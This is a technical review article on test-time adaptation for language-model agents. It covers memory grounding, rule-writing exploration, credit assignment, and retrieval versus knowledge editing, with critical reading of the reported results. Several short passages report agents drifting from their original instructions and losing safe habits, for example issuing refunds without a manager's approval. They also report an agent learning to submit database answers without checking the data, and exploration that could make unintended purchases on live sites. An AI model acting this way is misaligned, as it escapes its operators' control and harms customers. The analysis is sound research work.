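# Grounded test-time adaptation: keeping agents that learn in deployment tied to facts

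## What it means to adapt an agent in deployment and to ground the change

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over several steps. At each step, the model reads the task and what has happened so far, picks an action (a web search, a database query, an edit to a file) and sees the result. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as observing, optionally retrieving from memory, acting, receiving feedback and optionally updating the memory. An episode is one run on one task, from start to finish.

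Test-time adaptation is any change to an agent's context, stored memory or weights that happens during deployment and affects later steps. "Test time" is the machine-learning term for the period after training, when people are using the model. Developers want adaptation so that, for example, an agent that works in one code repository for months doesn't have to keep rediscovering the same conventions. But an agent can carry forward mistakes as easily as discoveries, and nothing automatically distinguishes the two in later steps. Grounding is an attempt to prevent this by making what the agent says, stores or learns depend on evidence that the agent did not produce itself. This evidence, called the factual source, can be a document, a database, a tool result, an observed outcome or an original record.

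Suppose an online shop runs a support agent. In March the agent opens the shop's policy page and stores the note "returns are accepted for 30 days". In June the shop cuts the period to 14 days. In July the agent tidies its notes and turns the old one into the general lesson "customers have about a month to send back anything they buy".

### From image classifiers to agents

Test-time adaptation predates its use in agents. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced "fully test-time adaptation" for image classifiers that meet blurred or noisy pictures after training. Their method needs no correct labels. It adjusts under 1% of the classifier's parameters to make its predictions on the incoming pictures more confident. This cut the error on a standard set of corrupted photographs to 44.0%, against 49.9% for a simpler adjustment of the network's normalisation statistics. Press,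 Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested longer runs, using streams of 7.5 million images with constantly changing corruptions. All but one of the leading methods ended up less accurate than a classifier that did not adapt. On the medium-difficulty streams, Tent averaged 1.4% accuracy and the unadapted classifier 17.3%, while restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps gave 38.9%. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, gained a further two to three points by resetting when the predictions show signs of drift, though *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy falls sharply right after each periodic reset. Researchers later adapted language models too. According to *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026), Hardt and Sun adapted a model on retrieved text in 2024, and Akyürek and colleagues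 adapted one on the worked examples supplied with a reasoning task. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, then adapted agents to unfamiliar websites and tools, and Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, updated an agent's weights in the middle of an episode.

### Three places to keep a change

An agent can use its current context, text memory or its weights to store what it learns. The context is the text the model reads at a given step, including instructions, conversation and tool results. Text memory consists of notes, lessons or records stored outside the model and added to the context later. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets.

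Strictly speaking, a model with a fixed architecture can adapt through only two channels, its context and its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent's behaviour as a policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, where $c$ is the context and $\theta$ the weights. Text memory works through $c$, but this section treats it separately because it outlives the conversation, which causes most of the trouble with the shop's note.

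Suppose first that the agent keeps the returns policy only in its context. It opens the policy page during a chat, and the page stays in context until the chat ends or newer text pushes it out of the limited window. Anyone with access to the session can read it. Nothing has to be undone afterward, because the next chat starts without the page and the agent must open it again. But if the shop changes the policy during the chat, the agent can keep giving outdated answers from the old page for a while.

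A note in text memory lasts until a person or the agent removes it, so the July customer gets the March answer. But people can read and repair this kind of memory. Hu and colleagues recommend it where an organisation needs to audit or correct individual entries, and *MAPLE* (2026), which describes an architecture for personalised agents, makes the same point with a user who can look up her stored preference and delete it. A shop employee who hears about the wrong answers can search the notes for "30 days" and fix the line. After the July tidying, though, that search finds nothing because the wording is now "about a month".

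Weights are the hardest of the three to inspect. If the shop fine-tunes the agent on its spring transcripts, the 30-day answer becomes a tendency spread over many numbers, with no single entry that someone can read. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) recommends keeping raw dialogue instead, partly because weight updates are expensive to revise and can interfere with other things the model knows. Weight updates also suit the pace of deployment poorly. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that retraining after every session is too expensive, and that fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions erodes general ability. Engineers commonly put the learned part in an adapter, a small set of extra weights beside the original model, so they can undo the change by removing the adapter. But this removes everything the agent learned in the spring, not just the 30-day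 answer.

Designers choose how long a weight change lasts. Wang, Hao and colleagues discard their adapter at the end of each episode, while Mirtaheri and colleagues keep theirs for the whole deployment. A fourth form, latent memory, fits none of the three places neatly. It stores the model's internal activations, which typically vanish with the session, as context does, but are about as unreadable as weights.

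### Where the new material comes from

A little notation helps. Let the agent's state at time $t$ be

$$S_t = (c_t, m_t, \theta_t),$$

its context, text memory and weights. New material $x_t$ arrives, and an update rule $U$ produces the next state:

$$S_{t+1} = U(S_t, x_t).$$

$U$ might append a line to the notes, rewrite them, or take a training step on the weights. With adaptation switched off, every episode starts from $S_0$. Running that version on the same tasks gives the no-adaptation baseline. Without this baseline, a rising score may only mean that the later tasks were easier.

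In March, $x_t$ was the shop's policy page. Had the page read 21 days, $x_t$ would have been different and so would the note. In July the agent read its own notes and wrote the new material itself, so $x_t = g(S_t)$, where $g$ stands for whatever the agent does to generate text from its current state. Substituting,

$$S_{t+1} = U(S_t, g(S_t)).$$

The equation no longer includes the shop, so nothing on its right-hand side changes when the policy does. The agent can only reorder what it holds, lose part of it or embellish it. If an agent keeps updating this way, each new state produces the material for the next update, and the adaptation runs in a closed loop. Self-produced material can still be useful, since an agent may combine two notes and draw a conclusion it had missed. But it can't be used to find an error already in the notes unless they contradict each other.

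Real systems mix the two sources. Wang, Hao and colleagues offer three choices of training text for updates during an episode: the agent's own latest message, the environment's latest response, or a progress summary written by a separate model call. The environment's response is the safe option in terms of content, but the agent's actions still determine which responses come back. For example, a support agent that never reopens the policy page gets no correction from it.

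Mirtaheri and colleagues observed something similar when they ran an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-9B through 109 tasks in four environments, scoring each task before the agent could learn from it. Replaying records of earlier attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%. But on the database-repair tasks, the agent with replayed records increasingly submitted an answer without first querying the database. Success on those tasks still rose, from 28.5% to 32.7%, and so did the number of wrong submissions. In the last task of one run, all sixteen attempts skipped the query, whereas the non-adapting agent queried every time. The grader rejected both sets of attempts because of the order of the rows, so querying would not have made that answer pass. Adding the weight updates restored much of the querying.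 These success rates and behaviour counts don't measure whether what the agent retained was true, and neither do the results of most experiments on adapting agents.

Tent shows a subtler mixture. Its pictures come from outside, but its learning target does not. The method minimises the entropy of the classifier's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $c$. $H$ reaches zero when all the probability sits on one class, whether or not that class is correct. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues had a reason for the choice: on their data, confident predictions were more often right. The update never tests whether this continues to hold, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, warns that errors can accumulate under entropy minimisation. Fresh input is therefore not enough for grounding if the agent also marks its own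 work.

### Grounding, drift and confabulation

A practical test of whether a stored statement is grounded in the evidence is whether the agent would have written something different if the evidence had been different. If the agent would have written the same thing regardless, the statement is not grounded, even if it happens to be true. A grounded statement can still be false, because documents contain mistakes and go out of date, as with the March note, which was grounded but wrong by the end of June.

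It therefore matters whether a note carries its provenance, a record of the evidence from which the agent derived it. If a note says "Returns are accepted for 30 days (policy page, read 4 March)", a later reader can see where to look and how old the reading is. Consolidation, the rewriting of several past records into a shorter general lesson, tends to drop the provenance first. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents that only append records from agents that curate their memory. This distinction is useful for grounding because an append-only store still has the original record to go back to.

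An independent check requires more than provenance. It tests a proposed change on evidence other than the material that produced it. Before writing the July lesson, the agent would need to open the current policy page, since rereading the March note would not be an independent check.

Drift is a gradual move away from the facts, or from the agent's earlier conduct, as adaptation continues. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both kinds: stored knowledge becomes less accurate through repeated summarising, skills become fixed around a clumsy workaround, and behaviour moves away from the original instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents which modify their own model, memory, tools or workflow can lose safe habits they had at the start. Either kind of drift can occur without the other. For example, the shop's agent might keep every fact right and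 still become more likely to issue refunds without asking a manager.

A confabulation is a statement or memory presented as fact that no available evidence supports. The more common word in this literature is "hallucination", which is broader. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, use "memorization hallucinations" for cases in which an agent relies on its memory without checking it and uses entries that are outdated, fabricated or conflated. For grounding, it helps to separate the outdated entries from the others. The 30-day note was stale. It once had a source, and rereading that source repairs it. The July lesson also extended the period to "anything they buy". If no version of the policy page ever covered clearance items or opened cosmetics, that extension is confabulation.

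### Three kinds of fact

The source that can ground a statement depends on what the statement is about. Facts about the world, such as the returns policy, come from documents and databases, and newer evidence replaces older. Facts about how the environment responds come from acting and observing the result. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent on an unfamiliar travel site expects the "Go" button to show flights, but it opens a date pop-up instead. A help page might mention the pop-up, but the agent can confirm it only by clicking. Facts about earlier interactions, such as what a customer asked for or what the agent told her, come from the original transcript or log. These facts never go out of date, though the record can disappear or the agent can replace it with a paraphrase.

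Existing taxonomies draw the distinctions differently. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework that many later designs follow, distinguishes semantic memory (knowledge about the world and the agent itself) from episodic memory (past experiences) and procedural memory (how to do things). *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the framework for naming the first two without giving them separate rules for updating. It proposes that new evidence should supersede a factual claim, while an experience should fade unless it becomes a lasting pattern of behaviour. The first rule is plainly right for the returns policy. The second is harder to accept when the record of an experience is the only factual source for what happened, because once the record has faded, nobody can check the pattern based on it.

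One conversation can involve all three kinds. In July a customer wants to return a kettle she bought 20 days ago. The policy page allows returns within 14 days. The refund form rejects the order as too old when the agent tries it. The chat log shows that the agent told her she had 30 days when she bought the kettle. None of these contradicts the others, and the shop may well decide to honour what its agent told her. If the agent "corrects" its memory by replacing every entry with 14 days, it gets the policy right but erases the evidence that it misinformed her.

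## Learning how an environment works before acting in it

An agent that has to click a button to learn what the button does can do some of this clicking before any user is waiting. Chen and colleagues used this idea in a method called dynamics grounding. They paired it with syntactic alignment, which adjusts the agent's choice of words while it works. Their paper, first titled *Grounded Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

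The two methods address different mistakes, and an agent can make both on the unfamiliar travel site. The site labels its search button "Go" and its destination box "dest_field". An agent used to other travel sites may try to click a "Search" button that doesn't exist, which Chen and colleagues call a syntactic mismatch. If the agent clicks "Go" but doesn't expect the calendar pop-up that follows, that is a semantic mismatch, because it knows the button's name but misunderstands what the button does.

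The agent gets no human demonstrations and no data collected from the site in advance, and user tasks arrive one at a time. It may explore the site beforehand, but without knowing what users will ask for.

### Dynamics grounding

To begin exploration, a language model reads a short description of the site and invents ten users, called personas, each with habits or motives that should lead to a different part of the site. One persona for the travel site is a first-time user who wants to see what happens if she searches for a flight without selecting a date. Chen and colleagues preferred personas to a simpler policy, such as visiting as many new pages as possible, because a persona gives the explorer a reason to take several connected steps.

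An agent then acts out each persona on the site, taking between four and forty actions. After every action, a model compares the page before with the page after and writes a rule:

$$(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) \rightarrow e_t,$$

where $o_t$ is the observation before the action, $a_t$ the action, $o_{t+1}$ the new observation and $e_t$ the rule. Each rule describes a starting state, an action and the change that followed. On the travel site, one rule is that clicking "Go" on the main page makes a calendar appear. The explorer sees the rules collected so far, and its instructions tell it to try things that aren't on the list.

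Most of these rules are useless. Scrolling down shows more of the page, and typing in a text box puts text in the box. So a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, goes through the list and removes whatever is trivial or repeated. Its instructions tell it to keep surprises, including buttons that do nothing when one would expect them to do something. On the test websites, o3 kept between 18 and 53 rules per site out of 334. (Chen and colleagues give the same starting figure of 334 for all five sites, which is odd for explorations of varying length.)

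For every later task on that site, the system adds the surviving rules, $E_{\text{clean}}$, to the agent's input:

$$\mathcal{I}' = [\mathcal{I}; E_{\text{clean}}],$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ holds the task instructions, the current page and the agent's past actions. The model's weights stay as they were. With the calendar rule in its context, the agent can plan to pick a date before it looks for flights.

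The same procedure works for agents that call software functions instead of clicking on pages, with exploratory goals replacing the personas. For example, one goal is to find out whether a command that creates a file accepts a full path or only a file name. A typical rule worth keeping is that searching messages before logging in returns an error.

### Syntactic alignment

Syntactic alignment changes a few numbers inside the model during the task. At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of hidden values and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). Chen and colleagues add a single vector $\delta$ to the hidden values $H$ just before this last step:

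$$\text{logits}' = (H + \delta)W^T.$$

The vector starts at zero. Before each action, the system takes one gradient step on it:

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{CE}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ measures how badly the model predicts each token of the current context from the tokens before it. The system resets $\delta$ to zero at the start of every episode, and at every new user message in the function-calling tests, so one task cannot interfere with the next.

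Working out the gradient shows what the vector can learn. If the loss is an average over the $n-1$ predictions in a context of $n$ tokens, the update is

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\Big(w_{x_{i+1}} - \sum_v p_i(v)\,w_v\Big),$$

where $w_v$ is the row of $W$ belonging to token $v$, $x_{i+1}$ is the token that came next and $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gave to $v$. The vector moves toward tokens that occurred and away from tokens the model expected. On the travel site, "Go" and "dest_field" occur, so they become likelier. Multiplying out the logits gives $HW^T + \delta W^T$, and the second term is the same at every position in the text. So $\delta$ can make the word "Go" more likely everywhere, but it has no room for a conditional fact such as "Go opens a calendar if the date is empty".

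This update does not depend on whether the text is true. An outdated page that gives the returns period as 30 days pushes the model toward "30" just as a correct page would push it toward "14". The context also includes the agent's own earlier actions, so a failed attempt to click "Search" pulls $\delta$ a little toward "Search". *Learning at Test Time*, a University of Waterloo thesis covering both methods, describes them as replacing labelled supervision with structure available at test time. For syntactic alignment, that structure is the wording of the context, and fitting it helps when the agent struggles with names and formats.

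### What the methods gained

Chen and colleagues tested web navigation on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites: a shop, the shop's administration panel, the code-hosting service GitLab, a map and a Reddit forum. Of these tasks, 48 require several sites. The benchmark scores answers by matching text, without a language model as judge. GPT-4.1 did the exploring for the results below.

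| Site | Tasks | Rules kept | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with rules | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 53 | 48% | 45% | 9% | 18% |
| Shopping Admin | 182 | 50 | 31% | 27% | 12% | 14% |
| Shopping | 187 | 52 | 37% | 33% | 18% | 26% |
| Reddit | 106 | 23 | 29% | 42% | 8% | 14% |
| Map | 109 | 18 | 28% | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| Multi-site | 48 | – | 2% | 23% | 12% | 12% |
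| Average as reported | 812 | – | 30% | 35% | 12% | 18% |

The reported averages for GPT-4.1 don't match the per-site scores above them. Weighting each site's score by its number of tasks gives 33.8% without the rules and 34.6% with them, a gain of about seven tasks out of 812. With the rules, GPT-4.1 completed about 20 fewer tasks on GitLab and the two shopping sites but about 27 more on the other sites. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for GPT-4o-mini, including its six-point gain, so the problem seems to be confined to GPT-4.1.

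Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that the rules raised GPT-4.1's success rate on the multi-site tasks from 2% to 23%. That is an increase from about 1 to about 11 of 48 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 2% baseline is strangely low, because GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, solved 12% of the same tasks without the rules, and the rules didn't help it there. Something besides ignorance of how the sites behave may also have held GPT-4.1 back.

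Chen and colleagues suggest that true information can make an agent worse at using ordinary sites like the shop because the rules mostly repeat information the model already has, and the longer input gets in the way. The rule counts fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 did worse on exactly the three sites where o3 had kept 50 or more rules, and better on the two with 18 and 23. But GPT-4o-mini improved on all three of the sites with long lists, using rules from the same exploration. Perhaps a model that can already navigate a shop gains less from the list, while the longer input hinders it just as much.

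The gain was clearer on function calling. BFCLv3, the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, has eight sets of functions, such as a file system, a ticket service and a trading account. It checks both the agent's calls and the state they leave behind. On tasks with several user turns, dynamics grounding raised GPT-4.1 from 55.5% to 64% and the small open model Qwen2.5-14B from 18.5% to 22%. With the same ten explorations but no filtering, GPT-4.1 scored 61%.

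Syntactic alignment needs access to the model's internals, so Chen and colleagues tested it on the open Qwen2.5 models. It raised the 14B model's score from 17% to 18% on WebArena and from 18.5% to 20% on BFCLv3. They also ran it on Tau-Bench, where an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers, and averaged five runs. The airline score rose from 21.6% to 25.2% and the retail score from 43.3% to 44.9%, about two extra tasks in each. One gradient step adds only 3% to the response time. But the gains depend on settings. The 7B model's BFCLv3 score fell from 9% to 8.5% with some of the larger updates, and the 32B model never gained more than one point.

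Combining the methods helped little. The combination scored 21% on WebArena against 20% for dynamics grounding alone, and 21% on BFCLv3 against 22%. On the multi-site tasks it scored 4%, below the unadapted model's 6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the two signals interfere, and suggest a controller that would choose between the methods based on the environment's complexity.

#### Against a trained world model

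The main alternative to a written list of rules is a world model, a separate model trained to predict what each action will do. Chen and colleagues compared their method, dynamics grounding, with Chae and colleagues' earlier world-model-augmented (WMA) agent. WMA creates 870 tasks, records an agent attempting them and trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the transitions. During a task, this model predicts which page each of the agent's candidate actions would lead to. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, WMA scored 13.5% on WebArena and dynamics grounding scored 18%.

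The written rules also took less computation. Simulating actions with WMA took about 140 seconds per step, while dynamics grounding needed 50 explorations across the five sites and no training. The exploration happens before the first task and uses about 7 million tokens per site. That comes to 35 million tokens for all five sites, or some 43,000 per WebArena task. This overhead would be negligible for a deployment that stays on one site for years, but one that visits each site twice would probably do better without the exploration.

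### How firmly the rules are tied to the site

The rules are based on information from outside the agent. If "Go" had opened a list of flights during exploration, the observation would have been different, and the rule presumably would have been too. In an ablation that supports this, GPT-4o-mini scored 19% with rules it wrote after exploring the sites itself, and 18% with rules from the stronger GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5-14B scored 20% both with its own rules and with GPT-4.1's. If the benefit had come from GPT-4.1's general knowledge of websites, the weaker models should have done worse with their own rules. The ablations don't include a more direct test, in which a model would write plausible rules from a site's description without visiting it.

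A language model writes the rule from the observation, and it can leave out a condition. In the travel example, the persona searched without a date, but the resulting rule was that clicking "Go" on the main page brings up a calendar, with no mention of the empty date field. If the site shows the calendar only when the date is missing, the rule is too broad, and an agent that has filled in the date will plan for a pop-up that doesn't appear.

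Some of the rules Chen and colleagues print contain inconsistencies that can't come from the website itself. Two of them describe clicks on the same "Country of Manufacture" menu on the same product page in the shop's administration panel. In one, the menu opens and lists countries. In the other, the click makes a group of form fields visible, although the rule's own starting state already shows them. The filter removed both rules as trivial, without assessing which was right. It had little basis for deciding, because o3 receives only the list of rules, not the pages they describe. In the function-calling version, the filter also rewrites the rules it keeps, replacing specific values with general descriptions.

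The instructions for writing rules have a similar weakness. They require descriptions based strictly on the log. But in the worked example for function calling, the agent lists, creates and enters a directory, while the rule is about creating a file called "testfile.txt", which appears nowhere in the log. A sample rule for websites begins on the Google homepage and ends with a dialog for jumping to sections of GitHub. The rule-writing model therefore had examples of ungrounded rules to imitate, though this doesn't prove that the rules used in the experiments were wrong.

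Nobody counted how many of the final rules were true. The experiments measured task success, and a false rule about a button that no task needs wouldn't change the score. False rules about other buttons might explain part of the losses on GitLab and the shopping sites, but there is no way to separate their effect from that of a longer input using the published numbers.

Dynamics grounding is also untested on sites that change over time. The agent explores once, before its first task, and the sites then stay the same. Suppose the travel site later replaces the calendar pop-up with a date field on the main page. The old rule stays in every prompt, and its three parts don't include when it was observed or which page it came from. The agent sees the current page at each step, so it may notice that the calendar is gone. Each time it acts on a rule, the next page also shows whether the rule's prediction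 was right, but dynamics grounding doesn't use this evidence. The agent can therefore recover within a task and still start the next one with the same false rule.

Exploring again would fix this, but it would use another 7 million tokens and could do harm on a live site. WebArena's sites are copies, so an agent can fill them with junk orders and forum posts without affecting a real business. On a real airline's site, an agent told to try unusual actions could accidentally buy a ticket.

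### Crediting actions instead of writing rules

An agent can also learn from its environment without putting the lesson into words. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) does this with EARN, a method that keeps the language model's weights fixed and records which actions led to points. The set-up resembles the one *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used for text-adventure games. The agent plays the same game for several consecutive episodes and keeps its memory each time the game restarts.

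Points alone are a poor guide, because a method that rewards whatever earned points will keep an agent repeating what it already does in every episode, such as finding a key and opening the first door. EARN therefore tracks a progress frontier, the score that the agent can already reach. The frontier is the highest score that appeared at least twice in the last five episodes, and it never goes down. If the last five scores were 10, 12, 10, 15 and 12, the frontier is 12, because the agent has reached 15 only once.

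After every five episodes, EARN takes the best of them and gives credit to the actions that led up to each increase in score. For a run of $L$ actions ending in an increase, the action at position $i$ receives

$$c_i = \begin{cases} 0.02\,\dfrac{i}{L} & \text{if the new score is at or below the frontier,} \\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{i}{L} & \text{if it is above the frontier.}\end{cases}$$

Four actions that take the agent beyond the frontier earn 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. Four actions that only repeat old progress earn between 0.005 and 0.02. A separate credit, computed after every episode, keeps some information from the other four games.

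When it is time to act, the language model proposes five actions and states how confident it is in each. EARN turns the confidences into probabilities $p^0$ and adjusts them with the credits recorded for the same situation:

$$p(a \mid s) \propto p^0(a \mid s)\, e^{0.75\,\hat A(s,a)},$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $\hat A$ the standardised credit. An advantage of one unit roughly doubles the odds of an action. Credits based on few records, or on records that disagree, count for less.

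In the last four episodes, EARN can also replay its best stored route without calling the model. Before each action, it checks that the current situation matches the one stored with the route. If they differ, the model chooses the actions for the rest of the episode. In the final episode of *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*, the agent replayed 22 actions and reached 12 points before a check failed. Using the model, it then reached 22 points, equal to its best score.

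#### Results and comparison

Sun and colleagues tested EARN on Gemma-4-31B, an open model, in five text adventures from the Jericho collection, five simulated science tasks from ScienceWorld and the survival game Crafter. They compared its average score over the last four episodes with those of five other methods that learn from experience without changing the model's weights. EARN had the best score in 23 of 33 settings and tied for the best in another eight, all of them in ScienceWorld. In *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*, with 50 episodes, EARN averaged 27 points and the next-best method averaged 8.8.

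The replayed episodes are the same four that count toward the score, so the measure favours an agent that has saved a good route and can repeat it. Switching off replay in the 30-episode version of that game cut EARN's average from 20.8 to 12. Switching off the five-episode credits while keeping replay had the same effect, so replay alone doesn't explain EARN's score. The credits computed after every episode were less reliable, helping in this game but hurting in *Zork III*, where the average rose from 4 to 5 without them. Sun and colleagues give one result per setting, with no error bars.

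EARN's records are harder to distort than written rules because the game determines the score and no model paraphrases what happened. Before replaying each action, EARN also compares the stored record with the current state, which dynamics grounding does not do. This check catches only differences that are visible before the action. If the travel site's "Go" button began to charge the customer's card while the page looked the same, the check would pass and the agent would click.

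The credits also contain much less information than a rule. They record that an action worked in a certain situation, but not why, and they require an environment with a score. A travel site, for example, doesn't award points for getting closer to a booking. Chen and colleagues designed their exploration for environments like this, where the agent can see what its actions do but gets no feedback on whether they were good.

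ScienceWorld changes the objects and materials from one episode to the next, so it gives some idea of how an agent performs when its stored experience no longer fits. On the task of testing whether an unknown substance conducts electricity, EARN's final average was 82 after 10 episodes, 77.5 after 20 and 60.5 after 30. Older records may have misled the agent, or the last few versions of the task may have been harder in the longer sessions. A baseline without adaptation, run on the same versions, could have helped distinguish these explanations, but all five comparison methods adapt.

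## Looking facts up or training them into the weights

An agent can learn how a shop's refund form behaves by clicking through the website, but the length of the returns period is stated in a document. When the shop changes that period, the agent needs the new figure. With retrieval, the agent fetches the document whenever a question calls for it. Alternatively, engineers can change the model's weights so that it answers without the document, either by fine-tuning it on text that states the new fact or by editing the place where the model seems to store the old one.

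### How each method works and where it can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the agent turns the customer's question into a search query. A retriever converts the query and every stored document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that roughly represent what a text is about. It ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The top few go into the context, and the model answers from them.

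Any of these steps can fail. The agent may not search, like the database agent that Mirtaheri and colleagues saw submit answers without running a query. The store may lack the June policy. If it holds both policies, the retriever may rank the older one first, because the two texts are nearly identical apart from the number. The policy page may contain a mistake. A model with the right page in its context can still answer "30 days".

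Fine-tuning trains the model on sentences that state the new fact. Each training step changes the weights a little to make those sentences more probable. This can make the model forget some of what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The model may also learn to repeat the sentences without being able to use the fact, for example to work out the last day a customer can return a kettle.

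Knowledge editing tries to change one association and leave the rest alone. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer's matrix $W$ turns a key $k$, the model's internal representation of a subject such as "the shop's returns period", into a value from which later layers read off the answer. To replace 30 with 14, ROME first finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model say 14. Then it changes the matrix so that the subject's key $k_*$ produces that value:

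$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys the layer normally receives. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $W'k_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output moves by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key with no overlap with it. A related subject, such as the shop's exchange period, can have a fraction between 0 and 1, which moves its value part of the way toward 14.

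Facts that depend on the date are harder to edit. ROME takes the key at the last word of the subject, and the model reads from left to right, so "the shop's returns period" has the same key whether the sentence goes on "in March" or "in July". An edit for July therefore also changes the answer for March. Two later methods are designed for many edits. MEMIT spreads a batch of them over several layers, while WISE writes them into a copy of a layer and selects either the copy or the original for each question.

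### Facts that keep changing

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared these methods on facts that changed repeatedly. They chose 10 to 20 frequently changing subjects in each of ten fields, including company leadership, sports transfers and economic policy. A language model extracted 513 dated facts from Wikipedia, covering changes between January 2024 and October 2025. For example, the list gives the world's richest person as Elon Musk on 1 January 2024, Bernard Arnault on 28 January, Jeff Bezos on 5 March and Arnault again on 2 April.

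Language models then drafted the questions and people checked them. Of these, 111 are historical questions about events before 2024, such as who was the richest person in March 2014. Another 513 need one dated fact each, 218 need several facts about the same subject, and 59 need facts about several subjects. To test general ability, Liu and colleagues added 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and called them commonsense questions. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly.

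They used three models whose training data end before 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They changed only Llama's weights, so its results allow the fairest comparison. In the table, LoRA is fine-tuning with an adapter. Plain retrieval gives the model the four most similar facts, while ReAct-style retrieval lets it search up to three times and decide after each search whether it has enough. Chronos is Liu and colleagues' own method.

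| Llama 3.1 8B | Historical | Current, one fact | Current, one subject over time | Current, several subjects | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% | 46% |
| ROME | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 45% |
| MEMIT | 25% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 43% |
| WISE | 47% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 47% |
| LoRA | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Plain retrieval | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% | 45% |
| ReAct-style retrieval | 6% | 65% | 47% | 32% | 48% |
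| Chronos | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% | 51% |

Llama answered 58 of the 513 single-fact questions without edits, but only 15 after ROME's edits. The edits also cut its correct historical answers from 51 to 12. A single edit that slightly affects neighbouring facts does limited damage, but the damage from hundreds of edits can add up.

WISE seems to fail differently. Liu and colleagues give an example where the edited model names Elon Musk as the richest person on all five dates they ask about, and they conclude that later edits overwrote earlier ones. That may be right, but WISE's scores are almost the same as the unedited model's in every column, so the edits may have had no effect, leaving Llama with the answer it learned in training.

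LoRA raised the number of correct single-fact answers from 58 to 365, so Liu and colleagues understate its advantage when they describe it as slightly better than the editing methods. But the fine-tuned model correctly answered only 9 of the 218 questions that need several facts about one subject. It also lost 12 correct historical answers and about five points on the commonsense questions. The gap between LoRA and the editing methods may be partly due to tuning, since Liu and colleagues picked LoRA's best checkpoint but ran the editing methods with the default settings from their original papers.

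Retrieval did much better on current questions but very badly on historical ones, where GPT-4o fell from 61% to 10% when it got plain retrieval. The prompt told the model to answer using only the retrieved facts, and the store held nothing from before 2024, so a model that followed the instruction had no basis for an answer about 2014. The drop therefore doesn't show that retrieval damaged the model's knowledge. A less restrictive prompt might have avoided most of the loss, but the comparison doesn't include one.

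### Learning a fact from a pass or a fail

The LoRA training data contained the answers, but an agent in deployment often gets only a signal that an attempt passed or failed. *Navigating the Cost-Performance Pareto Frontier of Test-Time LLM Agent Adaptation* (ICLR 2026) compares changing an agent's context or external memory with reinforcement learning on its weights. All the methods work with limited data and learn from feedback that a program can verify, such as unit tests. The study plots accuracy against the wall-clock time each adaptation takes. Adaptation helped most when a task needed better reasoning with knowledge the model already had, and gains were limited when the task needed new facts from the adaptation data.

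One reason is easy to derive for GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Mirtaheri and colleagues used. The agent makes $k$ attempts at a task, and the training step favours attempts that scored above the average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $A_i$ is the weight it gets in the update. Suppose a grader accepts only "14 days" and all sixteen attempts say 30. Every reward is 0, so every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing. If one attempt opens the policy page and answers 14, that attempt gets a positive weight, and the update makes opening the page more likely. It also makes the words "14 days" more likely, which will be a nuisance the next time the shop changes its policy.

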